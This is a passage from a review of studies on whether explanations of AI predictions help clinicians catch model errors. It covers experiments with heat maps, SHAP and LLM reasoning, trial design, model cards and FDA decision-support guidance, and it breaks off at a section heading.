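Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed AI support for diagnosing breast cancer. The clinicians first saw only the AI's suggestion. Later versions added a confidence score, a map of the tumour's location, and finally a more detailed map with the confidence score. According to Ud Din and colleagues' summary, the clinicians were less accurate with the detailed versions than with the suggestion alone and found the detailed versions harder to understand, while their trust did not change significantly.

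The confidence score may have caused much of the harm. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian and Asan, 2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that high scores raised clinicians' trust but led them to over-rely on the system, which lowered their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and less willing to agree with it. A busy doctor who sees a score of 95% can easily decide that a second look is unnecessary, even though the score gives no reason for the diagnosis. Some of the added features also increased the clinicians' stress.

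The experiment was an interrupted time series, in which researchers measure the same people repeatedly as conditions change. Participants may therefore have done worse later because they were tired, and there were only 28 of them. Still, the finding is evidence that extra explanation can do harm.

### Two encouraging results from small studies

Some small studies report large benefits. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heat maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they were seeing the same images a second time, which would probably have made them faster and more accurate anyway. A heat map over a tumour also shows that the network found something there, so the radiologists received a prediction along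 with the explanation. A fairer test would have reversed the order for half of the images and included a condition in which radiologists saw the prediction without a map.

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) compared explained with unexplained AI in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. Eight sleep specialists marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity. They worked without help, with unexplained AI or with explained AI, and the AI's marks appeared either from the start or only as a final check. When the specialists used the AI as a final check, their median performance in finding individual arousals was about 30% better with the explained version.

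The explained version displayed the model's confidence and decision threshold as well as feature attributions, so the benefit may not have come from the attributions. One of the two sets of correct answers also came from the clinical standard that the AI had learned from, and on that set anyone whose answers move closer to the AI's is likely to score higher. Using the AI as a final check gave more accurate counts of arousals, but most of the specialists preferred to have its help from the start, which was faster.

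### SHAP bars and hospital admission

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) studied a SHAP display for a decision much like the one on the surgical ward. Their tool, CORONET, helps staff decide whether to admit a patient who has both cancer and COVID-19. It gives a score from 0 to 3 and recommends admission if the score is above 1. Twenty-three doctors, nurses and other professionals considered ten invented patients. They saw only the score and recommendation for the first five, then also saw SHAP bars and a plot for the other five. The plot showed where the patient fell among earlier patients, with each earlier patient's score and outcome.

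Beforehand, 21 of the 23 said that an explanation of each recommendation was important, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was. Yet the display did not significantly change their trust, satisfaction or understanding. Opposite reactions offset each other in these averages. About a quarter found the explained tool more helpful for making safe decisions, and another quarter found it less helpful. When the tool agreed with them, 22% felt more reassured than before and 35% felt less so. The most favourable shift, which narrowly missed statistical significance, was in cases where they were unsure what to do. For these, 52% rated the explained tool as more helpful and 22% as less helpful.

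The researchers also timed the decisions.

| Median time per patient | Score only | Score with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with the tool | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Participant disagreed | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

Wysocki and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already thinks. A doctor who plans to admit a patient would see bars that point towards admission and stop looking, while one who disagrees with the tool would have more to consider. The pattern fits this, but the extra time for those who disagreed could be chance. Those who agreed may also have been faster because everyone saw the explained cases last. By then they knew the layout, and some may have lost interest, since nine finished the whole questionnaire in under 15 minutes.

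The fixed order also makes it hard to tell whether explanations improved decisions, because any difference between the two halves could come from practice or from the patients in each half. Each half included one deliberately wrong recommendation, which many participants followed.

### Which formats clinicians prefer

Brown and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians to compare feature attributions, counterfactuals and rules for five patients whom a model had classified as at high risk of deterioration. For each patient, participants listed the five measurements they thought best indicated the risk. They then saw the explanations one at a time, in random order, and could revise their list after each.

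| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in trust, from −2 (disagree strongly) to +2 (agree strongly) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Average number of measurements moved in the list | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions did slightly better on both. When participants rated the formats again after the last patient, the differences in trust were no longer statistically significant. Eighteen of the 39 wanted to see several formats together. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' views did not change, perhaps because nurses more often follow fixed protocols that an explanation would not alter.

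The study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. The model correctly predicted high risk for all five patients, so participants had no wrong predictions to reject and no low-risk patients to distinguish from high-risk ones. A revised list shows that an explanation influenced the participant, but the new list could be worse than the old one. Attributions also had an advantage because they covered five to seven measurements, compared with three to five for counterfactuals. The researchers had added to the attributions any measurement that appeared in the other two formats.

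Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) obtained a similar ranking from 12 cardiologists, an internist and two heart failure nurses in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. Each looked at one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure, explained with SHAP, counterfactuals and Anchors rules. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first and ten ranked Anchors last. They liked SHAP's coloured bars because they could understand them quickly. Ten remarked that the SHAP chart matched their own view of the case but, as with the intensive care staff whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed, such agreement is little evidence of whether the chart is faithful to the model.

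Some of the favourable comments are worrying. When interviewers asked what the SHAP chart showed about the accuracy of the prediction, nine participants answered positively, although SHAP values don't measure how often a model is right. Six saw counterfactuals as helpful for choosing treatment, but Haas and colleagues warn that this use needs careful limits.

Wording and layout also affect how clinicians receive an explanation. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) cites a controlled study in which 63 surgeons and physicians handled orders for blood products before operations. Explanations designed for clinicians scored higher for acceptance, trust and usability than plain SHAP charts. This is a good reason not to show surgeons raw SHAP charts, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of the orders, because a clear explanation can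 also make a surgeon more likely to accept poor advice.

Barbu and colleagues compared a chat assistant with a dashboard of charts, both using the same heart disease model and explanation methods. Ten people took part, but the researchers excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI help or other misconduct, and most of the remaining five were students. With the assistant, four of the five correctly named the input that mattered most for one particular patient. With the dashboard, all five instead named the input that mattered most across all patients, because the dashboard displayed both rankings side by side. One participant thought that Gemini, the language model behind the assistant, was making the heart disease predictions. A doctor with that impression might judge the predictions by how well the chatbot writes. All three participants who gave interviews wanted a single tool with both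 chat and charts. Five participants are too few to show how common these misunderstandings are.

### Local explanations against comparison images

Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared local and global explanations of AI advice on X-rays. According to Kraft and colleagues, radiologists were more accurate and more open to the advice when the explanation pointed to features of the X-ray (local) than when it compared the X-ray with prototypes (global). The kind of explanation affected their trust largely without their noticing.

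The word "global" could be misleading here. Jackson and colleagues use it for explanations of a model's design and overall performance, and report that local explanations did better in the two studies that compared them, raising performance in one and agreement with the AI in the other. Prinster and colleagues' experiment does not show that clinicians have little use for facts about the model as a whole, because its global explanations were comparison images. These resemble the output of a case-based system more than model-level information, and they contained nothing about where the system fails or how often.

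The result also complicates the case for showing similar examples. Ud Din and colleagues found the most consistently positive results among the 11 imaging studies that used examples, including similar cases and counterfactual images. They suggest that comparing examples makes clinicians think actively, whereas a heat map only requires them to look. But the study they treat as the strongest evidence tested 118 people who were not medical experts, and the advantage they report for counterfactual images was in ratings such as trust and satisfaction. In the study by Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), accuracy rose slightly, from 78.8% to 80.9%, when 16 doctors saw similar cases, but Prinster and colleagues' radiologists did better without comparison images.

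A third possibility is to explain a prediction in medical terms, such as by naming the anatomical landmarks that the model found. Studies of prostate MRI scans suggest that this may work better than heat maps. In one study, ten radiologists rated heat maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. In a companion study, heat maps did not help radiologists find more tumours. Seven radiologists who used an interactive system based on medical concepts scored the scans more accurately. But the systems also differed in other ways, and the groups were very small.

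Clinicians may not read explanations, whatever the format. Naiseh and colleagues, whose work Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists about explanations for cancer prescriptions. Some skipped the explanations because they took too long to read, repeated what the clinicians already knew or seemed irrelevant. Others misunderstood them or looked only for support for a decision they had already made. These habits may account for some of the null results.

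### How expertise changes the effect

Gaube and colleagues (2023) had 117 residents and physicians in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists examine X-rays with AI advice. Some of the images had marks pointing to the finding. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the marks made the non-radiologists more accurate but did not significantly help the radiologists. Radiologists would probably have looked at the marked areas anyway.

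The difference between the two groups is uncertain. The p-value was 0.042 for the non-radiologists, just below the usual limit of 0.05, and 0.12 for the radiologists, but establishing that the groups differ would take a direct comparison of the two effects. According to the study's title, the benefit applied to correct advice. The marks did not make either group more confident in its diagnoses, so a survey of confidence would have missed the non-radiologists' improvement.

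Of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, nine found that AI help, with or without explanations, benefited experts and less expert clinicians about equally, six found a larger benefit for less expert clinicians, and two found a larger benefit for experts. Experts also tended to trust AI less. Jackson and colleagues think the outcome depends on how good the clinician is compared with the system. Suppose a model is right in 85% of cases, and its explanations are so convincing that doctors always follow its advice. A junior doctor who is right in 70% of cases without the model would gain 15 percentage points in accuracy, and a specialist who is right in 92% would lose 7.

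On this account, explanations work by persuading doctors. If doctors instead use them to check the advice, experts should benefit more, because they know enough to recognise a bad reason. Some evidence supports this. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues describe, explanations helped experts but not other clinicians when the AI was uncertain, and in Cabitza, Natali and colleagues' study, seeing similar cases helped specialists most. But in another experiment, the experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. Experience evidently doesn't guarantee that a doctor will use an explanation to check the advice rather than to justify following it.

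### A trial that would settle the question

None of the imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed measured whether patients did better, and none followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to trust a system or stopped reading its explanations. Ud Din and colleagues call for large trials at several hospitals, with preregistered analyses. Jackson and colleagues want researchers to measure clinicians' attitudes, choices and accuracy together, which only five of the 45 studies they reviewed did. Without all three, it is hard to tell whether an explanation failed because clinicians ignored it or because it misled them.

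For the sepsis model, such a trial could randomly assign doctors to three groups. One would work without the model, one would see only the predicted risk, and one would see the risk with a feature attribution. Comparing the last two groups would show the effect of the explanation. The hospitals should randomize doctors, not patients, because a doctor who has learned from earlier attributions that the model depends heavily on lactate will remember this when a later score comes without one. The main measures could be how many patients with sepsis received antibiotics in time and how many patients without sepsis received them needlessly. Further measures could include deaths and time in intensive care.

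The trial would have to be large. Suppose 80% of patients with sepsis receive timely antibiotics when doctors see the prediction alone, and 84% when they also see the attribution. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, each group needs about

7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.16) / (0.84 − 0.80)² ≈ 1,450 patients with sepsis

If one patient in ten develops sepsis, that means following 14,500 patients in each group. Patients of the same doctor also tend to receive similar treatment, so each adds less information than a patient of a new doctor would. With 20 sepsis patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.05 between patients of the same doctor, the required number nearly doubles (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95).

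Reader studies on stored images are much cheaper, because the same doctor can judge each image with and without the explanation. If a heat map changes about 2.1% of answers and raises accuracy by 0.8 points, as the neurosurgeons' results imply, the number of answers needed under each condition is about

7.85 × 0.021 / 0.008² ≈ 2,600

That is roughly 100 surgeons with 25 scans each, about three times as many surgeons as Jin and colleagues recruited. Researchers would need somewhat more to allow for similar answers from the same surgeon. Such a study could identify explanations that change too few answers to justify a hospital trial, though it could not show what doctors do on a busy ward.

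## Whether explanations help clinicians notice wrong predictions

Supporters of local explanations expect doctors to use them to recognise wrong predictions. A rise in average accuracy can't show that they do, because any display that makes people agree with the software more often will raise their accuracy if the software is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of data and explanations.

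| | Overall advice only | Separate advice and explanations as well |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Responded appropriately overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Participants with the fuller display made appropriate decisions more often overall but caught fewer of the mistakes in the advice. If the advice had been right in only 40% of cases and people had behaved the same way, those with the fuller display would have made appropriate decisions slightly less often, about 52% of the time compared with 53%. Clinicians may not behave like these participants, but the calculation matters to doctors who receive sepsis alerts, because most of those alerts are false. A proper test has to include wrong predictions and count separately how often people follow them.

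### A trial with deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran such a test with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and published it in 2023. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. For each patient, they saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

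Participants judged two patients without help, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. For the next six, they also saw an AI model's ratings. Three of these patients had ratings from a standard model and three from deliberately biased models. A random half of the participants (226) also saw a heat map on the X-ray.

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat map coloured the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Another model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and its heat map highlighted body fat (Axios, *AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023).

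| Change from baseline, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points (2.2 in the table because of rounding), but this could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The best estimate is that heat maps undo about a fifth of the harm, though the trial doesn't rule out that they undo more than half.

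MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians accepted diagnoses of diseases the patients did not have. On these averages, AI help does more good than harm only if the model is biased for less than about a fifth of patients when clinicians see no heat maps, or less than about a third when they do.

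Jabbour told MDedge that the team had considered the heat maps obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the biased models. She thinks this is difficult because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. To reject the pneumonia rating, a clinician had to know that the colour marks what influenced the model, notice that it lay on bones, and conclude that the rating was not based on the lungs. A clinician who thought the colour marked abnormal areas might only have been puzzled, while another might have realised that the model was responding to age and found this reasonable, because pneumonia is more common in old people.

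The participants were web survey respondents with a median age of 34, and radiologists might have understood the heat maps better. But in an experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical details reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation method did not cause the failure. In an eye-tracking study that the review also cites, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

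### Six safety tests in medical imaging

Only 11 of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed considered safety, and six tested it explicitly, for instance by including wrong predictions. Two of the six found a benefit, one found no effect, one had mixed results and two found harm. In the study with mixed results, explanations made six clinicians more confident in the AI's predictions, right or wrong. By comparison, most of the reviewed studies that measured trust reported an increase.

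One of the two harmful results is less clear than the review suggests. Ud Din and colleagues report that clinicians in this study complied with 86% of deliberately wrong predictions. But the original paper, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), gives 86% as the average agreement across all ten patients that each clinician judged, and the AI was right about five of them. If the clinicians agreed with every right prediction, they must have agreed with 72% of the wrong ones to average 86%, and with more if they rejected any right ones.

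Agreement with the wrong predictions was high, at 72% or more, but the study can't show that explanations caused it. Ten clinicians judged whether patients with COVID-19 needed to stay in hospital, and all of them saw three explanations for every patient, so there was no comparison without explanations. Bergomi and colleagues also showed the five right predictions first, which may have led clinicians to trust the system before it made a mistake. Predictions counted as wrong if they differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. Interviews with two of the clinicians suggested that many of these patients were borderline, so agreeing with the AI may sometimes have been reasonable.

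### Which mistakes each explanation exposed

An explanation can help a clinician notice one kind of mistake but miss another. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) studied ten radiologists as they staged lung cancer, recording the extent of the main tumour and whether the cancer had reached lymph nodes or other organs. Each radiologist staged three patients, first alone, then with a mock AI recommendation, and finally with one of three kinds of explanation. The researchers altered one recommendation for each radiologist to create a disagreement.

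| Explanation | What it helped radiologists detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Mistakes in finding lesions | Little information about how the AI classified them |
| Decision tree | Mistakes in classifying lesions | More effort to read |
| Plot of concepts the AI had learned | Flaws in its general logic | Hard to interpret |

A heat map would leave a lymph node uncoloured if the software missed it, and a radiologist could spot this at once. If the software found the node but assigned it to the wrong group, the heat map would look right and only the tree would show the mistake.

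The concept plots showed that the AI used an oversimplified rule based on lesions' distance from the main tumour. Radiologists often noticed that something was wrong but blamed the explanation instead of the AI's logic. A developer who relied on their ratings might replace the plot and keep the faulty rule.

These findings about mistakes come from interviews. Across about 30 cases, only one radiologist changed a stage after seeing an explanation. The radiologists could already revise the stage after seeing the recommendation, so there was less left to correct by the time they saw the explanation. The researchers based the explanations on real radiology reports, which probably made them clearer than the output of an actual explanation method. All ten radiologists are among the paper's authors. They rated all three kinds of explanation as useful, but the statistical test compared their ratings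 with the lowest possible score, so any rating above the minimum counted in the explanation's favour.

### Written reasoning in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. Those who saw GPT-4's written reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

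Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the model can be used to check this conclusion. The ranges below cover both cases where the explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

| GPT-4's output | Its diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
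|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with written reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The claim holds only in comparison with the ranked list. Based on the published percentages, radiologists followed about 28 of 92 wrong diagnoses (30%) when these came with written reasoning, and about 34 of 120 (28%) when they came with little or no explanation. These figures don't measure over-reliance exactly, because they include radiologists who would have made the same mistake on their own.

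The 7.2-point gain in accuracy probably came mostly from sources other than radiologists noticing wrong diagnoses. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 was right about one more patient in 20, which could account for up to 5 of those points. Radiologists also followed right diagnoses more readily when they came with reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues found no significant advantage for written reasoning when they kept only the patients for whom GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy was 94% with written reasoning, 96% with the ranked list and 90% with little or no explanation. They note that this comparison leaves out the patients for whom AI help made the most difference. In a separate analysis of all the patients, which adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct answer were about two-thirds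 higher with written reasoning than with little or no explanation. Written reasoning may therefore help in some way beyond giving better advice, but the study is poor evidence that it does so by helping people catch errors.

The result for the ranked list is concerning because doctors routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses.

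In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) would discourage developers from showing users written reasoning at all because, they argue, text resembling human thought can make readers treat the model as an expert and defer to it. Their argument is conceptual, and the radiologists shown written reasoning were not noticeably more likely to follow wrong diagnoses than those given little or no explanation. But written reasoning can omit what determined the answer, so a radiologist who finds no medical error in it still can't assume the diagnosis is sound.

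### Lay people and primary care physicians

Readers need medical knowledge to find an error in an explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heat map or a language model's explanation (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*). The language model's explanations made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced physicians benefited whether the AI was right or wrong.

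Expertise may not fully explain this difference, because the groups had different tasks. According to TechFeed, the lay people only had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, while the physicians had to distinguish four conditions, including eczema and Lyme disease. The result for physicians is also unsettled. A later version of the study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, added 320 medical students. TechFeed reports that in this version the language model's explanations harmed the physicians' performance.

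### Designs that make clinicians check

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reduce over-reliance on AI. Designers can give people explanations or information about the AI's certainty, or they can make people consider the evidence for themselves. The second approach includes displays that leave more of the judgement to the doctor and rules about when she sees the prediction.

The simplest rule is to hide the prediction until the doctor has recorded her own opinion. In the dermatology experiments, Xu and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion first. A doctor who has already examined the man on the surgical ward and put his risk of sepsis at 15% can compare her estimate with the model's 40%, and the difference may prompt her to ask about salbutamol.

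But people who have made up their minds may also ignore good advice. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues answered before seeing the AI's advice and seldom switched, even when they were wrong and the AI was right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but barely helped afterwards. Explaining the advice may not solve this problem. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation. The explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same (49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after).

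Whether deciding first is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose deciding first leads doctors to reject 20 more of every 100 wrong predictions but also 10 more of every 100 right ones. It then prevents more mistakes than it causes only if over a third of the predictions are wrong. A hospital would also have to compare the harm from each kind of mistake, since ignoring a correct sepsis alert is usually worse than giving one unnecessary course of antibiotics.

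Another design presents arguments for and against a diagnosis. For the man on the ward, the screen might list his lactate, pulse and fever as evidence for sepsis, and his normal blood pressure and recent operation against it. Cabitza and colleagues (2025) call this approach "judicial" and tested it with ten clinicians. According to Ud Din and colleagues, it improved accuracy and brought the clinicians' trust closer to the system's reliability, compared with a single prediction. The review's only other positive safety test was the study in which 16 doctors saw similar cases. Its designers call the approach "frictional" because it deliberately slows the doctor down.

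Both tests were small, and explanations that require more thought take longer to use. Two clinicians timed by Bergomi and colleagues spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and over 30 seconds on a decision tree. The researchers think the extra effort might reduce over-reliance, but they couldn't test this because the clinicians saw every explanation before saying whether they agreed with the prediction. A list of arguments on both sides can also make a weak diagnosis look as well supported as a strong one.

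Miller (2023) proposed going further with "evaluative AI", in which the system makes no recommendation. The doctor chooses the hypotheses, and the system shows the evidence for and against each. She might enter sepsis, bleeding and a side effect of salbutamol, and compare the evidence in the record for each one. She then has no recommendation to accept without thinking, although the system could still select or present the evidence badly. However, she may get no warning of a disease she hasn't thought of, and giving that warning is the main purpose of a sepsis alert. In the paper, Miller argues for this design but does not test it with clinicians.

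### Trials with planted mistakes

Many studies include only correct advice, so they cannot show whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges this limitation. A better trial would give every group the same correct and incorrect predictions. This would prevent any group from benefiting from better advice, as the radiologists with written reasoning did. One group would see only the prediction, another would also see an explanation, and a third would record a judgement before seeing the prediction and explanation.

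A fourth group could see a scrambled explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers made such explanations by shuffling the contributions among the inputs, without telling the doctors. If doctors become as confident after a scrambled explanation as after a real one, they are probably not checking the explanations' content.

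The trial should include several kinds of wrong prediction, because an explanation cannot expose every kind of mistake. A heat map can show that a model relied on bones, and a SHAP chart can help a doctor notice that salbutamol is missing from the inputs, but neither will reveal that someone entered another patient's lactate result. The wrong predictions should also be about as hard to judge as the right ones. In some runs they should be rare, because people may become less watchful after a long series of correct predictions.

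The main measures would be how often clinicians follow wrong predictions and how often they follow right ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of wrong predictions that clinicians follow, each group needs about

7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290 judgements of wrong predictions

Spitzer's team had only 92 in the group with written reasoning. If each clinician judged five wrong predictions, each group would need at least 58 clinicians. Researchers can't ethically plant mistakes in the care of real patients, so they would have to use past cases or simulations. Hospitals could then test the most successful design on the wards. They would record the doctor's judgement before and after each prediction, and follow up the patients for whom the model turned out to be wrong.

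## What developers must tell clinicians about a model

Explanations of single predictions have a poor record of exposing mistakes, so what clinicians know about a model before they see its predictions matters a lot. Researchers have designed standard documents for this information, and lawmakers require some of it. In the United States, one of the broadest requirements ends on 28 December 2026.

### Model cards and the Model Facts label

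*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed a short standard document, called a model card, for any machine learning model. It covers the model's basic details, intended use, factors that may affect its performance, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Developers should report results separately for different groups of people, because a single accuracy figure can hide differences between them. In one of the paper's examples, a program looked for smiles in photographs, and a much larger share of the smiles it reported were wrong for older men than for other groups.

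A model card is also meant for developers, buyers and policymakers, so it can hold more than a doctor has time to read. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a one-page version for clinicians, the Model Facts label. The idea arose when a team at Duke University was preparing to introduce a model that predicts death in hospital. The team wanted to use it to identify patients who might need an early conversation about the goals of their care, but somebody asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

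*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes the one-page fact sheet that the team wrote for its model, which includes a warning not to use the model to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit their treatment. Some patients in the training data had survived only because of intensive treatment, so using the model in this way could have repeated the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma.

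The Model Facts label has seven main fields. For the invented sepsis model, at the first of the two hospitals described earlier, it might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name, locale and version | Ward sepsis model, first hospital, version 1 |
| Summary | Estimates an adult ward patient's risk of sepsis and raises an alert above a set level |
| How it calculates the risk | Combines lactate, heart rate, blood pressure and recent surgery, using patterns learned from earlier patients |
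| Validation and performance | Catches 60% of sepsis cases here; 25% of alerts are correct; of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 40%, 40 developed sepsis |
| Uses and directions | Examine the patient after an alert and look for other causes of the abnormal results |
| Warnings | Has no information about salbutamol, which can raise lactate and heart rate; no alert does not rule out sepsis; do not use in intensive care or after a first episode of sepsis; do not start treatment automatically |
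| Other information | Link to the local test results, date of the next test, person to contact |

The warnings about intensive care, earlier sepsis and automatic treatment come from Sendak and colleagues' example, which was also for a sepsis model. The salbutamol warning would help the doctor on the surgical ward most, because she would not have to notice that the drug is missing from the inputs. The label would not show how much the drug has raised this man's 40%.

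Sendak and colleagues want each hospital to have its own label, just as hospitals keep local figures on which antibiotics still work. The second hospital's label would have to show that only 15 of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 40% developed sepsis. They also want a committee like those that oversee medicines to approve the model and its label, and a record of changes that users can access. They consider the AUC useless to a clinician who has just received an alert, because it doesn't reflect how common the disease is or how well calibrated the model is.

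The label's designers presented it as a proposal that needed rigorous testing. They compared it to "Drug Facts" boxes, which researchers had already tested in several randomised trials. They did not settle where clinicians should find the label, for instance when an alert arrives as a text message and the recipient may not realise that a model produced it.

### The American exemption for software that clinicians can check

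Software for diagnosing or treating disease normally counts as a medical device in the United States. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments and monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and clinical guidelines.
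3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its maker intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, is the FDA's latest interpretation. It recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by providing information about the model as a whole. They should describe the software's purpose, its users and patients, and the inputs it needs. They should also describe the data in enough detail for a doctor to judge whether it represents her own patients, and report the validation results, including any groups for which performance is untested or varies a lot.

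The FDA also recommends giving clinicians information specific to the patient. The software should point out missing or unexpected inputs, and the agency thinks it helps to show how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's details to the criteria in a guideline. Makers should put the information that matters most for the decision first, to avoid overloading the reader. They should describe the software adequately even if it is complex or proprietary.

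In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA would regulate it as a device for three reasons. The doctor cannot tell which information from the record the program uses. She is not told how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity, or whether the validation data were independent. She also cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendation. A SHAP chart might show her those variables, but it would not give her the missing details about the cases and the validation data.

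The FDA lists software that detects sepsis and notifies a clinician as a device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. Explaining its predictions would not exempt it. FDA staff reason that a clinician with a critical, time-sensitive task probably has too little time to review the basis of a recommendation. Supporters of explanations of single predictions often have such a clinician in mind, so the agency's position counts against relying on explanations as the main safeguard in an emergency.

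The boundary is unclear, however. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not defined "time-critical", although the examples give some idea of what it means. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against certain software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events, but it would regulate the same software if the prediction covered the next 24 hours. It also does not intend to enforce those rules against software that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. A doctor could therefore receive antibiotic advice for a less urgent infection from software that the FDA has never reviewed.

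The exemption assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will use their own judgement, but the evidence does not support this assumption well. In Jabbour's trial, clinicians could see heat maps over bones and still followed the biased models. The legal test is whether the maker intends the software to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, not whether clinicians reject its mistakes. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test usability, but it does not ask for trials with wrong recommendations. Its guidance is not binding, and makers may meet the criterion in other ways.

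### Labels for regulated devices

For software that does count as a device, the labelling rules depend on the product, as with the order on triage tools. The FDA's more general advice is voluntary. In transparency principles published in 2024, the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts advised makers to show information about the model as a whole on the software's own screens when users need it. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA suggested that makers add a model card to their labelling and included an example card.

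### A disclosure rule that is about to end

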